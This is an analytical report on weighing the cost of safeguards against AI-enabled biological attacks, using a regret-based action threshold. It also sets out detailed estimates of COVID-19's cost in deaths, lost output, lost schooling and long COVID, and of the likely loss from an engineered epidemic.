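# Weighing the Cost of Doing Too Little Against Doing Too Much About AI-Enabled Biological Threats

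## Two kinds of mistake and the probability at which acting pays

An AI-enabled biological threat is the danger that someone will use an AI system to help obtain, design or make a harmful biological agent, and then release it on purpose. General-purpose language models can find and combine scientific information and help plan experiments. Biological models, trained on protein or genetic sequences, can predict what a sequence does and propose new ones. Researchers call the increase in a person's ability to do a biological task from using such a system "uplift". Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) conclude in their review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, that uplift exists but affects digital work more than physical work, where hands-on laboratory skill remains a substantial barrier. The same systems speed up research on vaccines and drugs, so restricting them can harm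 health as well as cost money.

Safeguards can act at several points between an idea and an epidemic. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA and RNA can check orders and customers' identities, a practice known as synthesis screening. Chan and colleagues regard synthesis as a critical control point because it turns a digital sequence into a physical molecule. AI developers can test their models for dangerous biological abilities before release and filter biological requests and answers. They can also limit who may use a model or withhold its weights, the parameters that would let anyone run and alter it.

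A government deciding whether to require one of these measures can make two mistakes. If it does nothing and an attack comes that the measure would have prevented, society suffers an underreaction loss, which is the avoidable harm. If it imposes the measure and no attack was coming, society bears an overreaction loss, which is the burden of the measure, including lost research and health benefits. An underreaction loss could reach trillions of dollars but occurs only in the rare year of an attack, while the overreaction loss is much smaller and recurs every year. Comparing the two therefore requires an estimate of how likely an attack is that the measure would prevent.

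### Four outcomes and the regret in each

Let C be the yearly cost of a measure and L the loss from one successful attack. Let p be the probability, in a given year, of an attack that would succeed without the measure. The risk reduction, r, is the fraction of that probability that the measure removes.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which looks for a common way to set danger limits for cyber and biological misuse of AI, calculates expected harm from similar parts: the number of attacks a year, the probability that an attack gets through every stage it needs, and the harm from a successful attack. The probability of getting through every stage is the product of each stage's probability of success, given that all the earlier stages succeeded. A safeguard that halves the chance at one stage therefore halves the overall probability, and r is 0.5. This holds only if the attacker has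 no other way through that stage. If there are two independent ways through, each with a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 36%. Closing one of them completely lowers that chance to 20%, so r is about 0.44.

Regret is the loss from a choice minus the loss from the best choice, given what happened. The table gives the expected loss and the regret for each combination, assuming rL is larger than C.

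| | An attack comes (probability p) | No attack comes (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Measure in place | Loss C + (1 − r)L; regret 0 | Loss C; regret C |
| No measure | Loss L; regret rL − C | Loss 0; regret 0 |

In the lower left cell, the measure would have saved rL on average and cost C, so the expected regret of having gone without it is rL − C. In the upper right cell, the whole cost was unnecessary, but this is hard to recognise in practice because a year without an attack looks the same whether the measure deterred someone or nobody was trying. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, cite the journalist James Fallows's observation that a politician who backs more security can never be proven wrong, since the absence of attacks counts as success and a new attack counts as a reason to add more security.

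Weighting each regret by its probability gives the rule. Adopting the measure carries an expected regret of (1 − p)C. Going without it carries an expected regret of p(rL − C). The measure is the better choice when

p(rL − C) > (1 − p)C.

Both sides contain −pC, which cancels and leaves p × r × L > C. Dividing by rL gives

p > C/(rL).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the yearly probability of an attack above which the measure is worth its cost.

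Comparing expected losses gives the same answer without using regret. The expected loss in a year is pL without the measure and C + p(1 − r)L with it. The measure therefore lowers the expected loss exactly when prL exceeds C, or equivalently when p exceeds C/(rL), so both conditions give the same rule for when to act.

Suppose a measure costs $1 billion a year and removes 30% of the risk of an attack that would cost $10 trillion, a round figure of the same order as published estimates of COVID-19's cost to the United States. Here rL is $3 trillion, so the threshold is $1 billion divided by $3 trillion, or about 0.033% a year, which is one attack in 3,000 years. If the measure costs $100 billion a year instead, the threshold is about 3.3%, or one attack in 30 years. Over a century, a constant yearly risk of 0.033% gives a 3.3% chance of at least one attack, and a constant yearly risk of 3.3%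 gives a chance of about 97%. Someone who thinks an attack of this size is unlikely in the next hundred years, but not absurd, should accept the cheaper measure and reject the more expensive one.

The loss ratio, L/C, is 10,000 for the first measure and 100 for the second, but neither ratio justifies a measure without values for p and r. The "minimax regret" rule shows the problem with leaving probability out. Under this rule, the decision-maker picks the option whose worst regret is smallest. The worst regret is C from acting and rL − C from not acting, so the decision-maker would adopt every measure for which rL is more than 2C. In the example, that means approving spending of up to $1.5 trillion a year, whether an attack was likely next month or almost impossible.

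Mueller and Stewart found a milder version of this error in the work of the US Department of Homeland Security. The department often scored a potential target out of 80 for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, scored the likelihood of an attack out of 20, and added the two. Because the scores were added rather than multiplied, a vulnerable and important target would qualify for protection even if the chance of an attack on it were zero.

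Costs are also easy to understate. The same authors counted $85 billion of extra direct spending on US homeland security in 2009, compared with 2001, and another $47 billion in indirect costs. The indirect costs included $10 billion for passenger delays at airports and about $3 billion for extra road deaths, because some travellers put off by the delays drove instead of flying. Deaths caused by a security measure should be included in C.

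### Units for lives, illness and uncertainty

The rule needs L and C in the same unit, but most of the harm from an epidemic is not financial. Economists usually convert deaths into money using the value of a statistical life (VSL), the money value of preventing one expected death, which they infer from what people pay to avoid small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million. At that value, a loss of $10 trillion corresponds to a million deaths, before counting any economic damage. The VSL describes trade-offs over small risks and does not put a price on any particular person's life. The Congressional Research Service, in *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* (2010), found that some US regulations showed a net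 benefit or a net cost depending on the VSL that the agency used.

A VSL in its simple form counts a death at 85 the same as a death at 25 and leaves out illness. The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) accounts for both the years lost and illness. One QALY is one year of life in full health. A year in a state that people rate as half as good as full health counts as 0.5, and a death that cuts off 20 healthy years is a loss of 20 QALYs. Analysts can then put a money value on each QALY and count survivors' long-term illness along with the deaths.

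Deaths in an epidemic are hard to count because many people die without being tested, and others die because hospitals are full. Excess deaths are the deaths from any cause above the number expected from earlier trends. If a country would normally have 50,000 deaths in a season and has 62,000, the excess is 12,000. Two careful teams that use different expected numbers will report different totals.

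Almost every input to the rule is an estimate, often given with a 90% interval, the range that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. These intervals tend to be too narrow in a fast-moving field. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites forecasts made in August 2021 about four AI benchmarks. By June 2022, the results on two of the four were outside the forecasters' combined 90% interval, while good intervals would miss about one time in ten.

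An interval can straddle the threshold and still lead to a clear decision. Suppose an estimator puts the yearly probability of an attack between 0.02% and 0.5%. (This is Martin Hellman's range, which Shulman and Thornley also cite, for the yearly risk that a crisis like the Cuban one ends in nuclear war between the United States and Russia.) The 0.033% threshold for the $1 billion measure lies inside this range. But expected loss is proportional to p, so the decision depends on the mean of the estimator's beliefs. If those beliefs are symmetrical in ratio terms around a middle value of 0.1%, the high values raise the mean to roughly 0.16%, about five times the threshold, and the measure passes. The $100 billion measure fails because even the top of the range is far below its threshold of 3.3%.

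### The rule in weather forecasting and in security budgets

Meteorologists were the first to work out this logic, for people deciding whether to protect something against the weather. In the cost-loss model, protection costs C, and bad weather causes a loss of L if there is no protection. A grower who can protect an orchard from frost for $1,000, and who would lose $20,000 in a frost without protection, should act whenever the chance of frost is above C/L, or 5%. This basic version assumes that protection always works (r = 1). Glahn (2004), a meteorologist who worked alongside the pioneers at the US Weather Bureau, describes J. C. Thompson's 1952 paper and Thompson and Glenn Brier's 1955 paper as landmarks. Glahn also agrees that Allan Murphy had a major impact on how forecasters check and value their forecasts.

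In the model, the same forecast is worth different amounts to different people. According to Richardson (2003), in *Predictability and economic value*, the value of a warning depends on its hit rate (the share of bad-weather events it catches), its false alarm rate, how common the event is, and the user's ratio C/L. Suppose an event happens on 1% of days, and a warning catches 90% of events but also sounds on 10% of ordinary days. The chance of the event is about 8.3% after a warning and about 0.11% without one. The warning is useful only to users whose C/L lies between those two numbers. Users with a higher C/L should never protect, and users with a lower one should protect every day.

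Kaivanto and Kwon (2015) argue that the precautionary principle, the idea that society should sometimes act before there is firm scientific proof of harm, makes sense in exactly that last user's situation, where the costs and probabilities make it best to intervene every time, catching every real case and accepting every false alarm. They also object to using the scientist's customary 5% significance test in policy, because that standard stays fixed however lopsided the costs are. On their account, precaution is justified only for some combinations of costs and probabilities, which makes it hard to use as a general argument for safeguards.

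Security analysts reached the same formula through break-even analysis, in which they work out how much danger would justify money already spent. Mueller and Stewart define the benefit of a security measure as the probability of a successful attack, times the losses, times the reduction in risk. Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives a break-even probability of cost/(losses × risk reduction), or C/(rL). They applied it to the $75 billion a year by which US federal, state and local spending on homeland security and related intelligence had grown since 2001. They assumed that existing measures and an alert public had already halved the risk, and that the new money removed a further 45% of the original risk, which they thought generous. For attacks costing $100 million each, about the scale of the failed Times Square car bomb of 2010, the break-even point is $75 billion/($100 million ×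 0.45), or 1,667 attacks a year. A result greater than one is a number of attacks rather than a probability.

| Loss from one attack | Attacks that $75 billion a year must avert to break even |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | 167 a year |
| $5 billion (upper estimate for the London bombings of 2005) | 33 a year |
| $200 billion (the attacks of September 11, 2001) | about 1 a year |
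| $1 trillion | 1 in 6 years |
| $5 trillion (a nuclear bomb in central Manhattan) | 1 in 30 years |

Mueller and Stewart concluded that the spending as a whole had failed the test, in most cases spectacularly. Their later restatement, *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, is more measured and concludes that the increase was probably too large. Both judgments are about total spending. In the 2011 article, they accept that particular measures may well be worth their cost and call for a separate calculation for each. It makes sense to assess biological safeguards separately too, because their costs differ widely.

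US regulators use break-even analysis for a slightly different purpose, when they cannot put a number on a benefit. The main official guidance on regulatory analysis, Circular A-4 of the White House Office of Management and Budget, asks agencies to work out how small the unquantified benefits could be before the rule's costs outweighed its benefits. The office issued a new version in 2023, then withdrew it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). Sunstein (2024), a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, worries that an agency can name a break-even figure and simply declare that the benefits exceed it. Sunstein suggests looking for upper or lower bounds on the missing number, or for comparable cases where a value already exists, as it does for a statistical life. An agency that has neither should at least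 identify what information is missing.

For biological attacks, p is usually the unknown number, but the threshold can be used without knowing p exactly. Shulman and Thornley, who make a cost-benefit case for spending more against catastrophes, say their own risk estimates need not be perfectly accurate, since it is often enough that the risks exceed some low value. That is fair for cheap measures, where the threshold may lie well below any serious estimate of p, but it helps little with expensive ones.

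Mueller and Stewart are sceptical because terrorists have rarely done great damage, and they challenge anyone who expects worse to explain why terrorists would suddenly become much more capable. Uplift from AI is one possible explanation. Unlike a bomb, an epidemic also does damage beyond its target, so L may be far larger than in most rows of their table.

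## What COVID-19 cost in deaths and money

Applying the rule requires a value for L, the loss from one successful attack, but no modern attack has come close to causing a pandemic. COVID-19 is the best available benchmark because it is recent and researchers have studied its harms closely. These include deaths, lost economic output, missed schooling, and years of illness for some survivors. Published totals range from under $4 trillion to more than $75 trillion, mainly because researchers disagree about which losses to include and what money value to put on a death.

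### Counting the deaths

Most global comparisons start from figures published by the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency. For 2020 to 2023, WHO (2026) gives 7.0 million deaths that countries reported as COVID-19 and 22.1 million excess deaths. The excess figure includes people who died of COVID-19 but were never tested or had another cause on their death certificates, and people who died because hospitals were full or because they avoided care. Deaths that the pandemic prevented lower the figure. WHO's *Global excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) gives the example of lockdowns, which cut deaths from road accidents and seasonal flu.

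Both the expected deaths and the actual deaths are partly estimates. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) describes how WHO calculated them for 2020 and 2021. WHO projected expected deaths from the yearly trend and seasonal pattern in each country's past deaths, usually those of 2015 to 2019. Only 100 of its 194 member countries had national monthly figures for actual deaths, including 6 of 47 in the African region. For countries without figures, a statistical model predicted deaths from information such as the reported COVID-19 death rate, the share of tests that came back positive, the strictness of lockdowns and income level. India had figures for 17 of its 36 states and territories, which WHO scaled up to an estimated 4.74 million excess deaths (95% interval 3.31 million to 6.45 million), nearly a third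 of the world total.

The choice of trend can change the estimate even in a country with excellent records. The team first estimated 195,000 excess deaths for Germany. An adjustment for incomplete records had raised the German figures for 2016 to 2018 but not for 2019, so the fitted curve dipped at the end and projected too few deaths for the pandemic years. With the unadjusted figures and a straight-line trend, the estimate fell to 122,000.

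PAHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) announced WHO's first global estimate, which covered only 2020 and 2021. Msemburi and colleagues later revised it slightly to 14.83 million. WHO's new total of 22.1 million is higher because it also covers 2022 and 2023. The figure for 2021, the worst year, is 10.4 million in both versions. For 2020, WHO has lowered its estimate from 8.0% above the expected number of deaths to 6.2%, which implies about 3.5 million excess deaths instead of 4.5 million. With 3.3 million in 2023, that leaves about 4.9 million for 2022, so the two added years contribute roughly 8 million deaths.

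The later years are also harder to interpret. According to WHO, there was nearly one additional death for each reported death in 2020 and about nine by 2023. WHO attributes much of the later gap to countries testing less.

The gap between reported and excess deaths also varies between countries. In 2020 and 2021, the United States had about 932,000 excess deaths, 10% more than the roughly 847,000 reported. Msemburi and colleagues found that excess deaths were about equal to reported deaths in Tunisia, 2.6 times as high in South Africa, 12 times as high in Egypt and more than 20 times as high in Algeria. Most of the uncounted deaths were outside rich countries, which affects any estimate of their monetary value.

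### Putting a money value on the deaths

The most widely used global figure comes from the economist Kip Viscusi. Viscusi (2023), in *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card*, started with a US value of a statistical life of $11.4 million, which comes from studies of the extra pay that workers require for riskier jobs. Viscusi then scaled that value to each country's income per person:

VSL in country = $11.4 million × (country's income ÷ US income)^ε

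The exponent ε is the income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL changes when income changes by 1%. Viscusi's main estimate uses an elasticity of 1, so a country with half the US income has half the US VSL. This gives a VSL of $9.4 million for Germany, $2.0 million for Brazil and $240,000 for Bangladesh. Reported deaths worldwide totaled 6.65 million up to January 1, 2023. Multiplying each country's deaths by its VSL and adding the results gives a global mortality cost of $29.4 trillion.

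The United States had 1.12 million of those deaths, or 17% of the reported total. At $11.4 million each, they come to $12.7 trillion, which is 43% of the cost. Germany's cost is higher than Brazil's, at $1.5 trillion against $1.4 trillion, although Germany had less than a quarter as many deaths.

If every death were valued at the US figure, the same 6.65 million deaths would cost $75.8 trillion, and the US share would fall to 17%. With an elasticity of 1.5, the total would fall to $24.1 trillion, the US share would rise to 53%, and the value for Bangladesh would be only $40,000. Viscusi defends income-based values by saying that they measure what each society would pay to reduce risk, not the moral worth of a life. That is reasonable for a comparison with the cost of a safeguard, since people also judge that cost against their incomes. But income-based values produce a low estimated cost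 for an epidemic that kills mostly poor people. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026) calculated such values for 182 countries in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, and they say that analysts using them must also show how benefits and costs fall on richer and poorer people.

The US value is uncertain. *Modeling the potential economic benefits of an oral SARS-CoV-2 vaccine* uses the US health department's range for 2021, which runs from $5.4 million to $17.5 million, with a central value of $11.5 million. Across that range, the US deaths alone would cost between $6 trillion and $20 trillion.

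The mortality cost also depends heavily on whether it is adjusted for age. According to *COVID-19 Mortality and Progress Toward Vaccinating Older Adults*, people aged 60 and over accounted for more than 80% of COVID-19 deaths in countries at every income level. Viscusi reports that valuing the years of life lost, instead of giving every death the same value, would cut the mortality cost by about half. WHO's figures are roughly consistent with this. Gavi's *Global health progress has stagnated, putting countless lives at risk, WHO warns* gives 336.8 million years of life lost for the 14.9 million excess deaths of 2020 and 2021, or about 23 years per death. That is a little over half of the 40 years that workers, on whom the US value is based, might have left on average. Viscusi adds that the cost of illness among survivors may be as large as this reduction or larger. An analyst can therefore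 skip the age adjustment, but should not then add the cost of illness separately.

Viscusi's estimate covers reported deaths only. It averages $4.4 million per death ($29.4 trillion divided by 6.65 million). Applying that average to all 22.1 million excess deaths would give $98 trillion, which is far too high because rich countries are heavily over-represented among reported deaths. UN News' *Nearly 15 million deaths directly or indirectly linked to COVID-19* reports that 15% of the deaths in the first WHO estimate were in high-income countries, 81% in middle-income countries and 4% in low-income countries. Msemburi and colleagues place more than half of excess deaths in the lower-middle-income group. The table below applies rounded values in line with Viscusi's country figures to a similar split.

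| Countries by income | Share of excess deaths | Assumed VSL | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15% | $8 million | $1.20 million |
| Upper-middle | 28% | $2 million | $0.56 million |
| Lower-middle | 53% | $0.4 million | $0.21 million |
| Low | 4% | $0.1 million | less than $0.01 million |
| All | 100% | | about $1.98 million |

At this average, 22.1 million deaths cost about $44 trillion, less than half of the $98 trillion. The result depends most on the share of deaths in high-income countries, which account for about 60% of the cost. The share of deaths used here is for 2020 and 2021. If it was 20% over all four years, the total would be above $50 trillion.

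With the same split, the values in Pega and colleagues give an average of about $3.4 million and a total of about $76 trillion. These values are in international dollars, which adjust for lower prices in poorer countries and so make incomes there look larger. Both methods are legitimate, but a total in international dollars should not be added to output losses in ordinary dollars.

### Lost output

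Economists measure lost output by comparing what the economy produced with what they had expected before the pandemic. If forecasters expected an economy to produce $100 billion, $103 billion and $106 billion over three years, and it produced $95 billion, $100 billion and $105 billion, it lost $5 billion, $3 billion and $1 billion, for a total of $9 billion.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has published several estimates of the pandemic's global economic loss. In January 2021, its chief economist, Gita Gopinath, put the loss at $22 trillion for 2020 to 2025 (Malay Mail, 2021). By July, the figure was $15 trillion for 2020 to 2024 (Derhally, 2021, *Swift action prevented Covid-induced recession from being three times worse, IMF says*). In *A Disrupted Global Recovery*, Gopinath (2022) lowered it to $13.8 trillion for the same period.

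The $13.8 trillion figure is still standard, though it is a forecast from early 2022, not a measured outcome. *Avoiding Trillion-Dollar Delays* (Agarwal, 2025) repeats it in a study of why some countries lost more than others. Agarwal calculates each country's loss as the difference between IMF forecasts from autumn 2019 and autumn 2021. He chose the 2021 cut-off to exclude the effects of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so the figures for 2022 to 2024 are projections.

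The IMF later gave much smaller numbers. In October 2023, its head, Kristalina Georgieva, said that the world had lost $3.7 trillion in output from successive shocks since 2020, according to WSLS's *IMF chief says the global economy has show resilience* (2023). In April 2024, she put the loss at $3.3 trillion, according to Philippine News Agency's *IMF chief warns against weak global economic growth* (2024). A better recovery than forecast could explain some of the drop from $13.8 trillion, but probably not all of it, since much of the loss had already happened by 2022. More likely, the smaller numbers measure the gap in a single year. The IMF's October 2023 outlook charted the shortfall that way, comparing output in 2023 with projections from January 2020.

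Low- and middle-income countries bore nearly two-thirds of the total losses, according to Agarwal. Georgieva said in 2023 that the United States was the only major economy back on its pre-pandemic path.

Some of the lost output came from illness and death, and some came from the response, as governments closed businesses and borders and many people chose to stay home. In a comparison of 126 economies, Agarwal found that countries with lockdowns one standard deviation stricter than average lost about 7 percentage points more of GDP over the period. Part of this correlation may reflect countries with worse outbreaks imposing stricter rules. Policy also reduced the loss, and the IMF said in 2021 that the 2020 recession could have been three times worse without swift government action.

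Whether to count the losses from the response depends on the question. A safeguard that stops an epidemic from starting also prevents the lockdowns, so L should include the whole loss. However, the output loss is not a fixed amount per infection or per death. A disease twice as deadly would not necessarily cause twice the output loss, because governments and the public would respond differently. An analyst also cannot add the output losses of a world with strict lockdowns to the deaths of a world without them.

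### Lost schooling and long COVID

Output figures that stop in 2024 leave out most of the cost of school closures, because most of the children affected had not yet started work. According to Gopinath, students in middle- and low-income countries had on average 93 more days of nationwide closures than students in high-income countries. Economists estimate the cost from how much learning the children missed and how much that will lower their earnings. Suppose a child who would have grown up to earn $10,000 a year loses half a year of learning. If each year of learning raises earnings by 9%, the child will earn $450 less a year, or $18,000 less over 40 years of work. Discounted at 3% a year, with work starting eight years from now, the loss is worth about $8,000 today.

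The World Bank, UNESCO and UNICEF estimated in *The State of the Global Education Crisis* (2021) that this generation of students could lose $17 trillion in lifetime earnings at present value, more than the total output loss for 2020 to 2024. This is the least certain of the large figures because it depends on the discount rate and on how much of the lost learning students later recover, and few of them have entered the labour market.

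The cost of long COVID, meaning symptoms that persist after the infection, is hard to estimate for a different reason, which is that estimates of how common the condition is vary widely. Conservative ones put it at 2% to 7%, while a review of 144 studies arrived at 36%. CIDRAP's *Long COVID takes $1 trillion global economic toll each year, analysis suggests* describes a review that puts the cost at about $1 trillion a year, or 1% of world output. The article also cites a model that estimates annual losses of $3.7 trillion, 59% of them from lower quality of life. That figure matches one that the Harvard economist David Cutler published in 2022, but his was a one-time total for the United States, so multiplying it by several years would count the same losses repeatedly.

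### The $16 trillion forecast for the United States

Cutler had earlier worked with Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, on the best-known estimate of the pandemic's total cost. They published it in 2020, when the outcome was still unknown. According to Harvard Magazine's *Economic damages of pandemic estimated at $16 trillion*, they assumed that the pandemic would be largely under control by the autumn of 2021, and they added four components:

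- $7.6 trillion of lost output, from projections by the Congressional Budget Office;
- $4.4 trillion for early deaths, from 625,000 deaths at $7 million each;
- $2.6 trillion for long-term complications among survivors;
- $1.6 trillion for worse mental health, assuming that the effects last one year.

The $16.2 trillion total was about 90% of a year's US output. Cutler and Summers used it to argue for more testing and contact tracing, and calculated that spending $6 million on them would avert $176 million of losses.

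Cutler and Summers' forecast was too low on deaths. The country had about 847,000 reported deaths by the end of 2021 and 1.12 million a year later. At the original $7 million each, the 1.12 million deaths come to $7.8 trillion. At Viscusi's value per death, they come to $12.7 trillion, nearly three times the forecast loss from deaths. Cutler's later estimate of $3.7 trillion for long COVID is also above the forecast's $2.6 trillion. The output forecast now looks too high, since the US economy was back on its earlier path by 2023. The total may therefore have been roughly right, but with much more of the loss in deaths and much less in output than Cutler and Summers expected. There does not seem to be an equally well-known update of the mental health component.

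### Adding the parts without counting them twice

Adding lost output to the value of lost lives counts some income twice, because a VSL already includes it. Pega and colleagues explain that the amount people will pay to avoid a risk of death reflects both the earnings they would lose and the less tangible value of being alive. If someone dies at 40, the VSL includes the wages that person would have earned, and the lost output includes the work they would have done.

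For COVID-19, the overlap is small. If 20% of the 22.1 million people who died were under 60, and each would have produced $25,000 a year for four more years, they would have added about $0.4 trillion, or 3% of the $13.8 trillion in lost output. Most of the loss came from living people who worked less. The overlap would be much larger for a disease that killed mainly young adults. It would also be larger if an analyst added the lifetime earnings of the dead as a separate item.

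Long COVID has a more serious overlap with the output gap, which already includes the earnings lost up to 2024 by people too ill to work. Only the loss in quality of life should be added for those years. Lost schooling overlaps very little with lost output before 2024, but would overlap with any output estimate that ran for decades.

The table combines these worldwide figures, in trillions of dollars. The middle and high columns use the $44 trillion value for excess deaths, which is not adjusted for age.

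| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 14.7: Viscusi's total for reported deaths, halved for age | 21.9: excess deaths, halved for age | 43.7: excess deaths, with no age adjustment |
| Lost output | 3.7: Georgieva's 2023 figure, read as the whole loss | 13.8: Gopinath's forecast through 2024 | 13.8: the same |
| Long COVID | 0 | 2.4: $1 trillion a year for 2021–2024, counting only the 59% for quality of life | 8.4: the same, plus $1 trillion a year for 2025–2030 |
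| Lost schooling | 0 | 0 | 17.0: no recovery of the learning |
| Total | about 18 | about 38 | about 83 |

The low total is hard to defend as a best guess, because it excludes most of the people who died and probably includes only one year's output gap rather than the whole loss. The middle total uses a cautious figure for schooling, and including the full $17 trillion would raise it to about $55 trillion. The 59% share comes from a model of the United States, so it is only a rough guide for the world. None of the totals includes mental health, for which this report has no comparable worldwide figure.

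Valuing every death equally, wherever it happens, can give an even higher total. At $11.4 million each, the 22.1 million excess deaths alone would come to about $250 trillion, or roughly two and a half years of world output. These losses all come from a single pandemic, and the expected yearly loss from future pandemics also depends on how often they occur.

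## What an engineered epidemic might cost

Estimates of the loss from an engineered epidemic have to rest on indirect evidence, and analysts produce them by building scenarios or making forecasts. In a scenario, they choose a set of events and work out the consequences, without saying how likely those events are. In a forecast, they estimate how probable different outcomes are, usually starting from something that has happened many times, such as natural epidemics. A scenario can show how bad a particular event would be, but the rule p > C/(rL) requires an average loss, which only a forecast can supply.

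### Attacks that do not spread

The best-documented small attack is the mailing of anthrax letters in the United States in 2001. At least 22 people fell ill and five died, according to *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Methyl Bromide*, a study of building decontamination, and the environmental clean-up cost about $320 million. Security Magazine's *White Powder Threats Continue to Today* (2012) attributes that figure to researchers at Concordia University in Montreal, who found that crews had checked 26 buildings and cleaned seven. At the US value of a statistical life that Viscusi used, $11.4 million, the five deaths come to $57 million, less than a fifth of the clean-up cost.

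A larger attack with a similar agent would have a very different balance of costs. In *The economic impact of a bioterrorist attack*, Kaufmann, Meltzer and Schmid (1997) modeled attacks that exposed 100,000 people in the suburb of a major city to the agents of three diseases that rarely or never spread from person to person. The table gives their results for the case where nobody receives preventive treatment after the attack. The last column applies Viscusi's value to the same deaths.

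| Disease | Deaths | Published cost | Deaths at $11.4 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brucellosis | 413 | $0.48 billion to $0.58 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Tularemia | 6,188 | $3.9 billion to $5.4 billion | $71 billion |
| Anthrax | 32,875 | $18.1 billion to $26.2 billion | $375 billion |

The published costs are low because Kaufmann and colleagues valued each death at the person's lost future earnings and housekeeping, which came to $790,440 at a 3% discount rate and $544,160 at 5%. Inflation since the 1990s explains part of the gap between the last two columns, and the rest arises because a VSL covers more than lost earnings. The model also leaves out decontamination, long-term illness and lost commerce. These omissions are serious for a small attack, since decontamination was the largest known cost of the 2001 letters. They matter less for the anthrax scenario, where deaths make up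 99% of the published cost.

The loss also depends on how quickly the response begins. In the most favorable version of the anthrax scenario, starting preventive treatment on the day of the release saves $22.4 billion, while starting on the sixth day saves only $1.0 billion. Even without treatment, the number of people exposed in the release limits the damage from anthrax, but a contagious agent can spread beyond the people first exposed.

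### Deaths in an epidemic that takes off

The most explicit forecast for a contagious agent comes from *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), which considers attacks by individuals and very small groups. As part of a larger probability model, the paper estimates that a released virus that "takes off", meaning that it kills at least 10,000 people, would kill 2.5 million, with a range from 0.1 million to 10 million.

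Righetti used natural epidemics as a proxy for engineered ones. A pattern that Marani and colleagues found in epidemics since 1600 implies an average of 2.2 million deaths for each year that an epidemic lasts. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) adjusts that work, and Righetti reads the adjusted version as implying 1.5 million. Righetti assumed that an epidemic lasts two years, so the averages per epidemic are double these figures. *Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2018) implies a much higher average of about 20 million deaths per event, but it models only moderate and severe influenza pandemics. Most of the other averages that Righetti compared lie between 1 million and 4.5 million.

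Righetti then took 2.5 million deaths as the mean of a range from 100,000, representing Ebola, to 10 million, representing an outbreak slightly smaller than COVID-19. Both ends are open to question, since the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016 killed only about 11,300 people and COVID-19 caused 22.1 million excess deaths, more than twice the upper end. If the range covers the middle 90% of a lognormal distribution (one that is symmetrical in ratio terms), only about 1.4% of the epidemics that take off would kill more people than COVID-19 did, which is a low forecast for a virus chosen to cause harm. Righetti uses a higher figure, 10 million deaths with a range up to 100 million, for a future in which AI or other tools help people discover new dangerous viruses.

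Righetti also values each death at $8.75 million, plus $0.57 million in lost output, which brings the cost of 2.5 million deaths to about $23 trillion. The $8.75 million is a US value applied to deaths worldwide, and Righetti accepts that lower values are defensible. Replacing it with the average of about $2 million per death from the COVID-19 calculation lowers the total to about $6.4 trillion.

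### Why the average is far above the typical case

The 2.5 million figure is a mean, and most epidemics that take off would kill far fewer people. The table illustrates why with made-up numbers for 100 epidemics.

| Number of epidemics | Deaths in each | Total deaths | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20,000 | 1.2 million | 1% |
| 30 | 200,000 | 6 million | 5% |
| 9 | 5 million | 45 million | 40% |
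| 1 | 60 million | 60 million | 53% |
| 100 | | 112.2 million | |

The median epidemic kills 20,000 people. The mean is about 1.1 million (112.2 million divided by 100), or 56 times the median. The worst epidemic accounts for more than half of the deaths, and without it the mean would be about 0.5 million. The median shows how bad a typical attack would be, but L in the action threshold has to be the mean, because the safeguard would prevent the worst epidemics along with the mild ones.

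Real estimates of the average also depend heavily on the largest epidemics. When Righetti dropped epidemics with more than 100 million deaths from the historical distributions, the averages fell from 1–4.5 million deaths to 0.4–1.1 million. In the instructions to the experts who reviewed the model, Righetti showed that a lognormal range of 0.1 million to 10 million has a mean of 2.7 million, and that ruling out anything above 10 million lowers the mean to 1.7 million. The median of the full distribution is 1 million.

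The distribution in Glennerster and colleagues is more lopsided. They measure severity, i, in deaths per thousand people worldwide per year, and count epidemics above 0.001, which is about 8,000 deaths a year at today's population. For an epidemic above that size, the probability that its severity exceeds i is

(1 + 1.41 × (i − 0.001)/0.0113)^(−1/1.41).

Setting this to one half gives a median severity of about 0.014, or roughly 110,000 deaths a year. The mean is about 0.23, or 1.8 million deaths a year, which is 16 times the median. The mean is finite only because they cap severity at 17.8 per thousand, based on the highest published toll for the 1918 influenza, 100 million deaths. Without a cap, a distribution of this kind has no finite mean when its exponent is greater than 1, and here it is 1.41. No epidemic in the record is large enough to show where the cap should be.

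### Worst cases

*Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, ran with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. Fourteen senior figures from government, industry and research responded to a fictional pandemic, which an extremist group with trained biologists had caused with the help of AI tools. In the scenario, about 857 million people had caught the disease 13 months after the first reports, and about 60 million of them (7%) had died.

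Those totals are precise only because a model produced them. The participants called the scenario plausible and wanted early action to prevent it, but the report gives no probability for it. The toll also depends on the designers' assumptions. NTI's fourth exercise in the series used a different fictional virus and produced 2.2 billion cases and more than 120 million deaths. The exercises are useful for testing plans and for assessing how a safeguard would look in the worst case, but they are not evidence that an engineered epidemic would kill 60 million people on average.

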